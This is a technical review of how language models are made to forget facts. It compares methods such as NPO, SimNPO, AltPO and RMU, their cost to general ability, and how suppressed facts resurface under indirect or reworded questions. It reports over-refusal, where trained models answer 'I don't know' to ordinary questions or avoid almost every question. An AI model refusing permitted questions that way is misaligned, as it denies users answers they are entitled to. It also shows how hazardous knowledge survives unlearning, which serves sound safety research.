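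Zhang and colleagues prove that in logistic regression the weights now drift away with the logarithm of the number of steps, rather than in proportion to the number of steps as under gradient ascent. The drift slows but never quite stops. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the TOFU experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step to the typical size of its recent gradients. If w shrinks for every answer at once, AdamW will cancel some of the effect. Answers the model has already forgotten still count for less than the others, though, and the retain term still gains influence as the forget term weakens.

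In practice NPO was far steadier than gradient ascent. With a retain term, it mostly produced fluent answers with the wrong facts, similar to those of a retain-only model. Raising the weight on the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting score and general performance, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while the NPO term changes its content. At a weight of 5 the forgetting score fell again, presumably because the forget term was then too weak. With the weights tuned for each task, the method could make a model forget as much as 90% of the TOFU authors by the benchmark's own measure.

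NPO's weaknesses come from its use of the original model as a reference. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that w starts close to 1 for every answer, because training begins from the original model. Until w falls and shrinks the updates, NPO behaves much like gradient ascent and can do similar damage. Each answer's gradient is also a sum over its tokens, so long answers get a larger share of the update. In a test of forgetting ten TOFU authors, Forget Quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

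NPO was worse at removing facts that the model had memorised strongly. The original model gave these facts a high probability, so even a modest fall makes r small, and NPO's updates weaken before it has removed them. Forget Quality on these facts was near zero. Fan and colleagues also found that some NPO models responded to questions about forgotten facts by repeating the same words.

### SimNPO

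SimNPO removes the original model from the formula. Fan and colleagues replace r with q, the typical probability of one token in the answer (the geometric mean over all its tokens), which makes the loss

(2/b) × ln(1 + q^b).

The multiplier on the gradient-ascent gradient becomes 2q^b/(1 + q^b) divided by the number of tokens. Dividing by length means that a 50-token answer no longer outweighs a 10-token one merely by being longer. The fraction depends on how likely the answer is now, regardless of its probability under the original model. With b = 2, the fraction is about 0.9 when the typical token has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.02 when that probability is 0.1. A strongly memorised fact therefore keeps getting large updates until the model has stopped giving it.

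With SimNPO, the developer no longer has to keep the original model, or its probabilities, available during training. On the task of forgetting ten authors with Llama-2-7B, SimNPO raised Forget Quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99 with almost the same general performance. Fan and colleagues also compared the two methods on a small GPT-2 model trained on sequences of made-up states, where they could control how long each sequence was and how well the model had memorised it. SimNPO forgot more evenly than NPO across short and long sequences, and across strongly and weakly memorised ones.

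Still, q doesn't measure what a model without the fact would do. A retain-only model might give the correct answer a fair probability, and SimNPO will keep lowering the answer's probability below that level, only more slowly. Fan and colleagues' formula also has an optional margin that makes forgetting stricter, but they normally leave it at zero because raising it can speed up the loss of other abilities. In the CleanSlate result, SimNPO suppressed far less of the requested text than UNDIAL did when the forget sets were built by search, which is evidence against SimNPO being a generally stronger method.

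### AltPO

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all lower the probability of the old answer without showing the model what to say instead, so some of the lost probability goes to nonsense. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) restores the half of preference training that NPO dropped. Its method, AltPO, first prompts the model to write several plausible answers that change the facts. For the question about Al-Kuwaiti's parents, one might make the father a baker and the mother a nurse. Training then favours the invented answers over the true one, and also includes the usual retain term.

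In the notation used for NPO, the forget loss is (2/b) × ln(1 + (r/s)^b), where s is the invented answer's current probability divided by its original probability. The loss falls when the true answer becomes less likely or the invented one becomes more likely.

Mekala and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones matter. Training only on the invented answers produced almost no forgetting. On the task of forgetting 20 authors, it gave a Forget Quality of effectively zero, against 0.74 for the full method. The model can evidently learn a new answer while the old one stays likely enough to be detected, so teaching a false fact may not be enough to overwrite a true one.

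The invented answers made the model more coherent. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, gave AltPO's replies to questions about the forgotten authors 0.86 out of 1 for being sensible and consistent with the question. NPO got 0.20 in the paper's main comparison and 0.52 in a second one, so the size of the gap is uncertain. AltPO lost most of its points because of slightly altered names.

Using several invented answers matters because a model trained on only one will repeat it confidently, replacing a private fact with misinformation. Forget Quality was 0.06 with one alternative per question, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. This uneven pattern gives little reason to think five is the right number elsewhere. A small model asked to write the alternatives may also follow the instruction badly and leave part of the true answer in them. A model that was never trained on the TOFU authors can write them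 instead, which avoids this problem, and Mekala and colleagues got about the same results that way.

AltPO works only on facts in question-and-answer form. To remove a whole subject, as in WMDP, a developer would first have to turn it into questions and answers.

### Redirecting the model's activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, changes a model's activations when the text is about the forgotten subject. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token and passes to the next layer. Because RMU doesn't use the probabilities of answers, the forget set can be plain documents, with no questions or answers.

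Write M(x) for the activations that a chosen layer produces on text x. The forget loss is the average over the forget set of

‖M(x) − c·u‖²,

the squared distance between the activations and a fixed target. Here u is a direction of length 1 that the developer picks at random before training, and c sets how far along it the target lies. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the recipe for u, which is to draw each of its numbers from between 0 and 1 and scale the whole list to length 1. The retain loss is the average over the retain set of

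‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²,

where M₀ is a frozen copy of the original model. Text about the forgotten subject thus ends up with nearly the same meaningless activations whatever it says, while other text keeps the activations it had before.

Li and colleagues compute both losses at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to apply the method to a 34-billion-parameter model. The later layers keep their old weights but receive input that no longer carries the usual information. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that this altered input makes the model less confident about its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

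An early version of RMU, called CUT, computed its direction by taking the model's activations on a prompt describing a novice in the subject and subtracting those on a prompt describing an expert. It then pushed the activations along that direction so that the model would respond more like a novice. RMU keeps the same retain term but uses a random direction.

RMU's results depend heavily on its settings. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tuned the target layer, the layers to update and the coefficient c separately. Dang and colleagues found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. They proposed Adaptive RMU, which scales the target's distance with the size of the original activations instead of using one value of c throughout. In the CleanSlate tests that used the test passages as the forget set, RMU cut recitation of the requested works by 98.8%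 on Llama-3.1-8B but by only 24.5% on Qwen3-8B. Jha and colleagues link the poor Qwen3-8B result to RMU's sensitivity to its settings.

Choosing the retain set is also difficult. Li and colleagues collected retain texts on ordinary biology and computing, but found that the method worked better with unrelated Wikipedia text, since the model could relearn some of the forgotten subject from material close to the forget set. With the Wikipedia text, however, the model also lost introductory virology and computer security, which it should have kept. The retain term can only preserve activations on text similar to the retain set, and general Wikipedia articles do little to distinguish hazardous virology from textbook virology.

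### Training the model to say "I don't know"

Refusal-style training replaces each answer in the forget set with one of Maini and colleagues' stock replies, such as "I don't know". It then trains the model on these question-and-refusal pairs in the ordinary way, usually with a retain term. The loss is −ln of the probability of the refusal. It cannot fall below zero, and the updates shrink as the refusal becomes more likely, which prevents the runaway updates that wreck a model under gradient ascent.

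The model can learn to refuse too broadly, and Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way reply "I don't know" to common-sense questions. Mekala and colleagues argue that training a model to give stock replies also has to change the weights more than training it to give plausible false answers, because stock replies ignore the question and differ so much from what the model would otherwise say. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes a version that addresses the overuse of refusals by rewarding normal answers on the retain set and refusals on the forget set at the same time.

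The larger objection, raised in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), is that teaching a model to refuse gives it a new reply template but doesn't eliminate the knowledge stored in its weights. The loss doesn't measure how likely the old answer is, so if the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.95, the loss is down to 0.05 but the old answer can still be the most likely alternative. Ren and colleagues sort methods by aim, putting refusal-style training and RMU under suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO under removal.

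One practical advantage of a refusal over an invented answer is that it doesn't mislead the user. Mekala and colleagues leave open which behaviour is better and suggest that developers first make the model forget and then train it to respond as they prefer.

### Leaving the weights alone

Some methods change only what goes into the model. Gupta and colleagues tested two of them, SPUL and ICUL.

SPUL (soft prompting for unlearning) keeps all of the model's weights frozen. A model turns each token of a question into a list of numbers before processing it, and SPUL places a few extra lists, which don't correspond to actual words, in front of the question. Training adjusts these extra lists, with one loss for forgetting and another that keeps the model's probabilities on the retain set close to the original ones. The trained lists form a very small file that the developer attaches to each question.

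In-context unlearning (ICUL) needs no training. When a question about the forget set arrives, the program first shows the model a few retain questions with their correct answers and the forget question with a wrong answer, then asks the forget question again. Language models tend to follow examples in their prompt, so the model is likely to give the wrong answer.

For this to work, the program has to recognise forget questions, so the operator must keep a list of what the model is supposed to have forgotten. That would be awkward for someone who had asked for their data to be erased. The examples also take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. With both methods, Forget Quality fell to near zero as the forget set grew.

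Neither method protects against someone who has the weights, because that person can recover the original model by leaving out the added input. Both make sense only for a company that serves the model itself and controls every prompt that reaches it. Both are also completely reversible, so they can't permanently damage the model's other abilities.

The table sets out what each method changes and what the developer must have to use it.

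| Method | What it changes | Data it needs | Needs the original model during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Weights, to make the forget answers less likely without limit | Forget set | No |
| Gradient difference | Weights, as above, with ordinary training on what should stay | Forget and retain sets | Only in the KL variant |
| NPO | Weights, with updates that fade as an answer falls below its original probability | Forget set, usually a retain set | Yes |
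| SimNPO | Weights, with updates that fade as an answer's typical token becomes unlikely | Forget set, usually a retain set | No |
| AltPO | Weights, to favour invented answers over true ones | Forget and retain sets, several invented answers per question | Yes |
| RMU | Weights in a few layers, to redirect activations on the forgotten subject | Documents on the subject, general text to retain | Yes |
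| Refusal-style training | Weights, to make stock refusals likely | Forget questions, stock replies, usually a retain set | No |
| SPUL | Trained input placed before the question | Forget and retain sets | Yes, with its weights frozen |
| ICUL | Text of the prompt | The forget question with a wrong answer, a few retain examples | No training |

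## What forgetting costs in general competence

Every unlearning method that changes a model's weights can damage knowledge outside the forget set. Published estimates of this damage range from almost none to the loss of nearly everything that a general exam can detect. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers measure.

### The two TOFU scores

Forget Quality and Model Utility, the two scores that Maini and colleagues report for TOFU, both rest on clean queries.

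Forget Quality is computed from the truth ratio. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues prepare a reworded correct answer and several wrong answers of the same form. The truth ratio is the average length-adjusted probability of the wrong answers divided by that of the correct one. A model that has learned about Al-Kuwaiti's parents gives "florist" a much higher probability than "baker", so its ratio is far below 1. In a model that never saw the fact, the ratio is usually closer to 1.

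Maini and colleagues calculate this ratio for every forget question in both models, then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget Quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets had come from the same distribution. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the models differ. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, but it does not show that there is none.

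Model Utility combines nine scores. Maini and colleagues take three groups of questions (the retain set, real authors and world facts) and score each group by the probability of the correct answer, by word overlap with it, and by a version of the truth ratio in which higher is better. They combine the results with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. Suppose that eight scores are 0.6 and one is 0.1. The harmonic mean is

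9 / (8/0.6 + 1/0.1) = 9 / 23.3 = 0.39,

while the ordinary average is 0.54. If the weak score drops to 0.01, the harmonic mean falls to 0.08 and the average only to 0.53. A method therefore can't get a good result while ruining, say, the model's knowledge of real authors. The single number doesn't reveal what kind of damage occurred, though, because nine scores of 0.39 would give the same result as the example.

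### What short answers miss

All nine scores concern short factual answers. A model could keep them high and still lose the ability to write a fluent page, work through a problem in steps or stick to a word limit. MMLU tests these abilities even less, since the model only has to pick a letter.

Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods for making Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biosecurity texts. They then gave the model multiple-choice exams and two tests that require writing: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judged NPO about as harmless as RMU on the exams as a whole, but NPO did much worse on the writing tests. In one example, the NPO model picked a wrong letter on a WMDP question, which normally counts as successful forgetting. When it had to write out the answer, it repeated "@nate" over and over. Its scores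 for all four letters had dropped to similar low values, and nonsense tokens scored highest.

Exam scores reflected some of the damage. MMLU accuracy was 0.46 with NPO and 0.60 with RMU, so the two scores are hard to call comparable.

Refusal-style methods scored better on the writing tests than their reputation suggests. Direct preference optimisation, with a refusal as the preferred answer, left IFEval and GSM8K scores close to those of the original model. Training directly on fixed refusals did more harm, even with an added loss term to preserve normal answers. A short period of preference training beforehand reduced that harm.

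A model can also lose general competence before unlearning begins. Fan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on TOFU's invented authors substantially lowered its IFEval score. Comparing the unlearned model with the fine-tuned one leaves out this loss. A developer who wants to know the total loss from teaching and forgetting can measure it better by comparing the unlearned model with the model before fine-tuning.

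### Why the cost arises

Training on forget examples and training on retain examples changes the same weights. Researchers can measure this overlap by computing the gradient of the loss on each set, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

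If the forget and retain gradients are equally long and the cosine between them is c, a small step of gradient ascent on the forget loss raises the retain loss c times as much as the forget loss. When c is 0.99, the model loses what it should keep almost as fast as what it should forget. A developer can keep the retain loss roughly constant by subtracting the part of each update that lies along the retain gradient. The remaining update raises the forget loss at only 1 − c² of the original rate, which is about 2% when c is 0.99 and 75% when c is 0.5.

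*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* reports that this cosine was 0.990 in a plain convolutional image classifier and 0.999 in a ResNet, a deeper design. The researchers then kept training until the networks grokked, meaning accuracy on new images jumped long after the networks had fitted their training data. The cosine fell to 0.521 in the plain network and 0.426 in the ResNet. By the formula above, an update that spares the retain set would then keep 73% of its effect in the plain network, up from 2%, and 82% in the ResNet, up from 0.2%.

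The side damage also shrank after grokking, at least when the model had few images to forget. When the ResNet had to forget 15% of the images in two of its ten classes by gradient ascent, its test accuracy fell from 73.7% to 69.7% before grokking and from 80.7% to 80.4% after it. When it had to forget half of the images in those classes, accuracy fell to 12% before grokking and 16% after it, both close to guessing, so the lower overlap gave almost no protection.

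These cosines are indirect evidence about language models. The grokked networks classified every training image correctly, so their gradients were probably tiny, which may explain part of the fall in overlap. Grokking also took five to six times as much training as usual, and the paper presents it as a way to study unlearning but doesn't recommend that developers use it.

Phi-1.5 did not grok on TOFU as a whole, so the researchers compared facts that the model had learned well by the 20th of 100 passes with facts whose loss was still falling substantially after that. They measured extraction strength, which is how easily a text can be drawn out of a model. After gradient ascent on 50 question-answer pairs, extraction strength on the retain set fell from 0.649 to 0.605 for the early-learned facts and to 0.556 for the late-learned ones. The early-learned facts were also easier to forget. This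 fits the idea that neatly stored facts are easier to separate from the rest, but the researchers report no gradient overlaps for Phi-1.5, and the early-learned facts may have been more predictable.

### SUITE and its wider questions

Estimates of damage and forgetting depend on which retained facts researchers test and how they ask about the target. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, an evaluation that tests both more widely. It covers four topics that models know from pretraining: the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

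Each topic has 25 target facts. One is that the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question names the shuttle and asks for the time, while a reverse question gives the time and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question asks about the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. Every question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it. Indirect questions appear only in the test, so a model can't learn to recognise their form during unlearning.

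The retain questions are arranged by distance from the topic. The closest are about the *Challenger* shuttle itself, for example the year of its first flight, and more distant ones cover the shuttle *Columbia*, other space missions and unrelated accidents. Some have the same form as a forget question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt needed for the 100 metres. Others use a word from the topic in a different sense, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean.

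To see what the wider questions add, Peleg and colleagues also made a narrow training set, modelled on an earlier benchmark, with only direct forget questions and retain questions at a moderate distance from the topic. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on each set to forget the *Challenger* disaster. In the table, PDU treats unlearning as constrained optimisation, and JensUn and JensUn++ are the group's own methods. All figures are percentages.

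| Method | Narrow training: targets known, direct questions | Narrow training: targets known, all questions | Narrow training: other facts known | SUITE training: targets known, all questions | SUITE training: other facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
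| RMU | 4 | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

After narrow training, every method looked successful on direct questions, but three of them left at least 92% of the facts recoverable through other questions. For NPO and PDU, nearly all of the additional facts came from reverse questions, which may slightly exaggerate the problem because "*Challenger*" is a natural guess for any question about a shuttle breaking apart. Indirect questions also worked against RMU, and together with direct questions they recovered 80% of the facts.

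The same models had also forgotten too much. The original Llama answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle itself, but after narrow training with any of the methods, no model answered more than 16%. RMU's damage was in effect tied to the word "Challenger". The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten test questions that contained the word with a capital letter, including one about the Dodge Challenger car. When the researchers wrote "challenger" in lower case, the model gave ordinary answers again, though often wrong ones.

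Better training data helped most methods. With SUITE's training set, gradient difference kept 45.2% of other facts, up from 23.8%, and made the model forget more of the target. RMU still failed, even at higher learning rates. The highest rate left 76% of the target facts recoverable, while MMLU fell from 58.0% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing. Fan and colleagues ranked RMU as the best compromise between forgetting and general ability, but they tested it on whole documents about a hazardous subject, the use Li and colleagues designed it for. Its good record on side damage may not carry over to individual facts.

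### JensUn++ on three models

JensUn++ trains the model to answer forget questions with a refusal similar to its usual reply when it doesn't know something. For Llama, the refusal is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." On retain questions, the training keeps the next-token probabilities close to those of the original model. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so neither can grow indefinitely, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

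During training, the refusal comes straight after the question half of the time and after part of the true answer the other half, so that the model learns to stop even once it has started to reveal the fact. When Peleg and colleagues left out the partial answers, the model retained 48% of the *Challenger* facts, although the training loss had fallen below one millionth. The method also rescales the forget part of the update to balance it against the retain part, and pairs each retain question with a forget question of similar form. This pairing also improved forgetting in four other methods.

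In the main test, the models had to forget the four topics one after another. A language model scored answer quality by comparing their replies to 100 everyday prompts with the original model's replies, and a score of 50 means the two were equally good. The other figures in the table are percentages, and "nearest facts" are facts about the same person or thing as the target.

| Model | Method | Targets known | Gibberish on target questions | Other facts known | Nearest facts known | MMLU | Answer quality |
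|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 58.0 | – |
| | NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 24.0 | 58.2 | 37.5 |
| | JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 38.1 |
| | JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 38.7 | 57.8 | 48.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Original | 88 | 0.2 | 53.1 | 38.7 | 65.3 | – |
| | NPO | 36 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 25.3 | 66.0 | 46.4 |
| | JensUn | 4 | 73.2 | 47.9 | 24.0 | 64.1 | 40.3 |
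| | JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 50.1 | 29.3 | 64.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Original | 89 | 0.7 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 79.8 | – |
| | NPO | 5 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 9.3 | 78.6 | 12.5 |
| | JensUn | 2 | 91.9 | 52.5 | 38.7 | 79.7 | 27.3 |
| | JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.0 | 37.3 | 79.7 | 36.2 |

MMLU scores barely changed in any row. On Qwen, NPO lowered the score by only 1.2 points, but the model's knowledge of other facts fell by more than 21 points and its everyday replies became far worse. Someone who measured only MMLU would have concluded that this forgetting did almost no harm.

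JensUn++ did much better, losing 1 to 3 points on other facts. It was weakest on the nearest facts and, on Qwen, the quality of everyday replies. The nearest facts were tested with 75 questions per model, so Llama's fall from 44.0% to 38.7% amounts to four questions. The quality scores are also rough, because the judging model often reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two replies. They therefore counted a win only if it held in both orders. Even so, Qwen's score of 36.2 is far enough below 50 to suggest a real loss.

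Forgetting all four topics at once gave similar results. After JensUn++, the share of target facts still known was 8% for Llama, 0% for Ministral and 10% for Qwen, and the share of other facts known changed by less than two percentage points. For Ministral, however, knowledge of the facts closest to the targets fell from 38.7% to 22.7%. Prompts in French or Spanish, role-play and other tricks raised the share of target facts known by at most two percentage points. Further training on the retain set raised it to 11% for Llama, 23% for Ministral and 12% for Qwen.

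These are among the best results for small models, though they come from only four topics. Peleg and colleagues chose their settings using test results on the *Challenger* topic, so the other three topics are a fairer test. On Llama, none of the Salem or Jobs facts and 12% of the Spears facts still counted as known after the full JensUn++ sequence. The facts come from pretraining, so there was no retain-only model for comparison. A refusal can also hide a fact that is still in the weights.

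### Claims of nearly free forgetting

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the smallest losses. Its method removed nearly all of the target knowledge while reducing utility by 3.1% on MUSE, a benchmark that uses news articles and Harry Potter texts, and by 1.7% on WMDP.

KUDA is designed to avoid the overlap between forget and retain updates. Fang and colleagues first look for the layers that matter most for recalling facts by adding noise and restoring internal values, as Agrawal and Huang did. Within those layers, they change only the feed-forward part, which researchers think stores much of a model's factual knowledge, and leave the attention part, which combines information from different words, unchanged. The training pushes the activations on target text away from their original values.

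Before applying an update, they remove the components most likely to disturb retained knowledge. If X stands for a layer's inputs on retained text, W for its weights and Δ for the change, the aim is to have XΔ = 0. Then

X(W + Δ) = XW + XΔ = XW,

and the layer's output on that text stays the same. When target and retained texts share many features, a strict version of this rule leaves little room to forget anything. Fang and colleagues therefore relax it, which allows some disturbance in exchange for more forgetting. They report that the forget and retain gradients stay almost perpendicular during training.

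KUDA also worked on Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3, so the result isn't limited to one model. But passing MUSE and WMDP doesn't show that a method would pass SUITE. Peleg and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks, including these two, lack both indirect questions about the forgotten topic and questions about knowledge the model should keep at graded distances from that topic. Those questions exposed most of the failures on the *Challenger* topic. KUDA's figures are good evidence that it forgets with little loss of general competence on its two benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it preserves neighbouring facts.

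### A competition that scored general ability

Agrawal and Huang entered SemEval-2025 Task 4 with OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Teams in the competition had to balance forgetting against general ability. The organisers released 1,366 examples to forget and 1,414 to retain, and ran the final evaluation on a private set about twice as large.

The final score was the unweighted average of a task score, a privacy score and accuracy on MMLU. The task score was a harmonic mean of results on the forget and retain sets. The privacy score measured resistance to membership inference, an attack used to determine whether a model's training data included a given text. The original 7-billion-parameter model had an MMLU accuracy of 0.509. The table compares the top three teams on that model with Agrawal and Huang's own entry and two baselines.

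| Entry (7 billion parameters) | MMLU | Task | Privacy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.443 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.471 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.487 |
| Third-placed team | 0.436 | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.470 |
| Agrawal and Huang's entry | 0.275 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.711 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.269 | 0 | 0.912 | 0.394 |
| NPO | 0.463 | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.188 |

The top three teams' models lost between 7% and 14% of their original MMLU score, and only AILS-NTUA's also did well on both other measures. Its 13% loss is substantial, and much larger than the MMLU losses in SUITE.

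A plain average did little to stop ruined models from scoring well. Guessing gives an MMLU accuracy of about 0.25, so a 7-billion-parameter model could fall to that level and see its final score drop by less than 0.09. Agrawal and Huang's entry lost 46% of its MMLU accuracy and still scored slightly above the winner. They list it separately from the top three, presumably because the organisers excluded models that had lost too much ability. Gradient ascent failed the task entirely but still scored well above NPO, which had kept most of its MMLU accuracy. A harmonic mean would have given gradient ascent a score of zero.

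MMLU could not show how much general competence the smaller model lost, because the original 1-billion-parameter model scored only about 0.27, hardly better than guessing. The four leading entries scored between 0.242 and 0.250. Agrawal and Huang, who came second with 0.652 against AILS-NTUA's 0.688, report that their model kept 88% of its baseline accuracy, but it could not have lost much more on this exam, whatever had happened to its other abilities.

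Their trials on the public data suggest one way to limit the damage to the larger model. Training only the feed-forward parts of the first six layers left MMLU at 0.477, compared with 0.410 when they trained the attention parts as well. But the model still answered 29% of the forget questions correctly, compared with 15% when the attention parts were also trained. The choice of feed-forward layers matches KUDA's, but here it preserved more general ability while reducing forgetting.

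### Does a larger model forget more cheaply?

A larger model may have room to store facts more separately. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models at four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train each model to forget targets it knew from pretraining. In this method, the model generates several answers to a question, the training program scores each with a reward, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

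One reward went to answers that contained none of a list of words connected with the target. Another, scored by a language model, went to answers that were useful about the broader topic without revealing the target facts. Before using either reward, the researchers gave the models some ordinary training on answers of this second kind. The table gives median results over ten targets, on questions held back from training.

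| Parameters | Word-list reward: useful broad answers | Word-list reward: answers that leak | Judge reward: useful broad answers | Judge reward: answers that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6% | 3% | 98% | 1% |
| 1.5 billion | 2% | 1% | 99% | 3% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 33% | 98% | 2% |
| 7 billion | 96% | 50% | 98% | 2% |

When the reward came from the word list, the two smallest models learned to refuse or avoid almost every question, while the largest kept answering and leaked in half of its answers. Model size made almost no difference under the judge reward. We can therefore infer little about a small model's capacity to forget selectively from how it fails under a crude reward. Larger models depended more on the preparatory training. Without it, five runs began to learn under the judge reward at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion, one at 3 billion and none at 7 billion.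 The other runs failed because the models almost never produced a broad answer for the reward to strengthen.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, taught the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5 about 20 invented people, then made them forget four. The larger model seemed to keep more of both the target facts and its other knowledge. After NPO, it still gave 36.1% of the target details exactly, compared with 21.8% for the smaller model. It also gave 63.0% of the details it should have kept, compared with 50.5%. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the smaller model lost up to 2.6 points and the larger at most 0.7. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a larger model stores information more redundantly, which would protect both target facts and other knowledge.

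A duller explanation is that the training changed the larger model less. Both sizes had the same learning rate and number of passes, and a weaker dose of unlearning would also leave more of everything in place. One rough check is to subtract the share of target details still known from the share of other details kept. A wider gap means more selective forgetting. For questions that name the person, the gaps in percentage points are:

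| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Gradient difference | 46.0 | 37.4 |
| KL minimisation | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 29.3 | 20.1 |
| NPO | 28.7 | 26.9 |

The gap was narrower in the larger model with every method. On questions that gave only a picture, the larger model's gap was wider with three methods and narrower with two. Size may protect general abilities, but these results don't clearly show that it helps a model distinguish target facts from their neighbours. The choice of method mattered more, since gradient difference had the widest gap at both sizes. A fair comparison would adjust the training until both models had forgotten the same amount.

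### How much the model has to forget

Larger forgetting requests generally do more damage to the knowledge a model should keep. When Kwon and colleagues increased the forget set from one invented person to four, all five methods removed more of the target details but also lost more of the others, though the decline was less steep in the larger model. If the number of passes stays fixed, a larger forget set also means more updates, so some of the added damage may come from the extra training rather than the number of facts.

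In the Phi-1.5 experiments in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, the size of the forget set affected some unlearning methods differently from others. The table gives extraction strength for the early-learned facts, which before unlearning was about 0.65 on the retain set and between 0.60 and 0.66 on the forget sets.

| Pairs to forget | Gradient difference: forget set | Gradient difference: retain set | RMU: forget set | RMU: retain set |
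|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.348 | 0.620 | 0.560 | 0.643 |
| 100 | 0.291 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| 150 | 0.475 | 0.634 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| 200 | 0.470 | 0.621 | 0.110 | 0.212 |

With 50 pairs, RMU did almost no damage because it removed almost none of the target material. By 200 pairs it had removed most of the target material and most of the material it was meant to keep. Gradient difference removed more of the target material with 100 pairs than with 50, but retained less. With 150 and 200 pairs its retain score returned to about 0.62 or 0.63, but it removed less of the target material than with 50. A steady retain score can therefore accompany weaker forgetting, so the two columns are best read together.

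Damage may accumulate more slowly when the topics to forget are separate. On Llama, JensUn++ left 50.5% of the other facts around the *Challenger* topic intact after forgetting that topic alone, and 48.2% after forgetting three more. Agrawal and Huang attribute their 7-billion-parameter model's loss of ability in the SemEval competition partly to overfitting on the larger private dataset.

Comparisons between TOFU's task sizes also have a statistical problem, because Forget Quality is based on a p-value that depends on the number of questions. Suppose the largest gap between the truth-ratio distributions of the unlearned and retain-only models is 0.2. With the 40 questions of the 1% task, the p-value is about 0.4, and the model passes easily. With the 400 questions of the 10% task, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. The sharp drop in Forget Quality that Gupta and colleagues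 found for SPUL and ICUL on larger forget sets may therefore partly reflect a more sensitive test. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting the gap itself, or by testing the same number of questions at every size.

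## Whether forgotten facts come back under different questions

Someone who can only ask a model questions may still look for a forgotten fact by rewording the question, repeating it many times, or working out the answer from related facts. Tests on small models strongly suggest that some facts survive unlearning, but it is much less clear how many, because testers can mistake a wrong answer or a good guess for a recovered fact.

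### Eight kinds of prompt

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods to that same model. Clean queries gave these scores:

| Method | Forget Quality, 1% task | 5% task | 10% task | Model Utility across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.487–0.500 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.479–0.529 |
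| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.484–0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.495–0.496 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228–0.230 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 |

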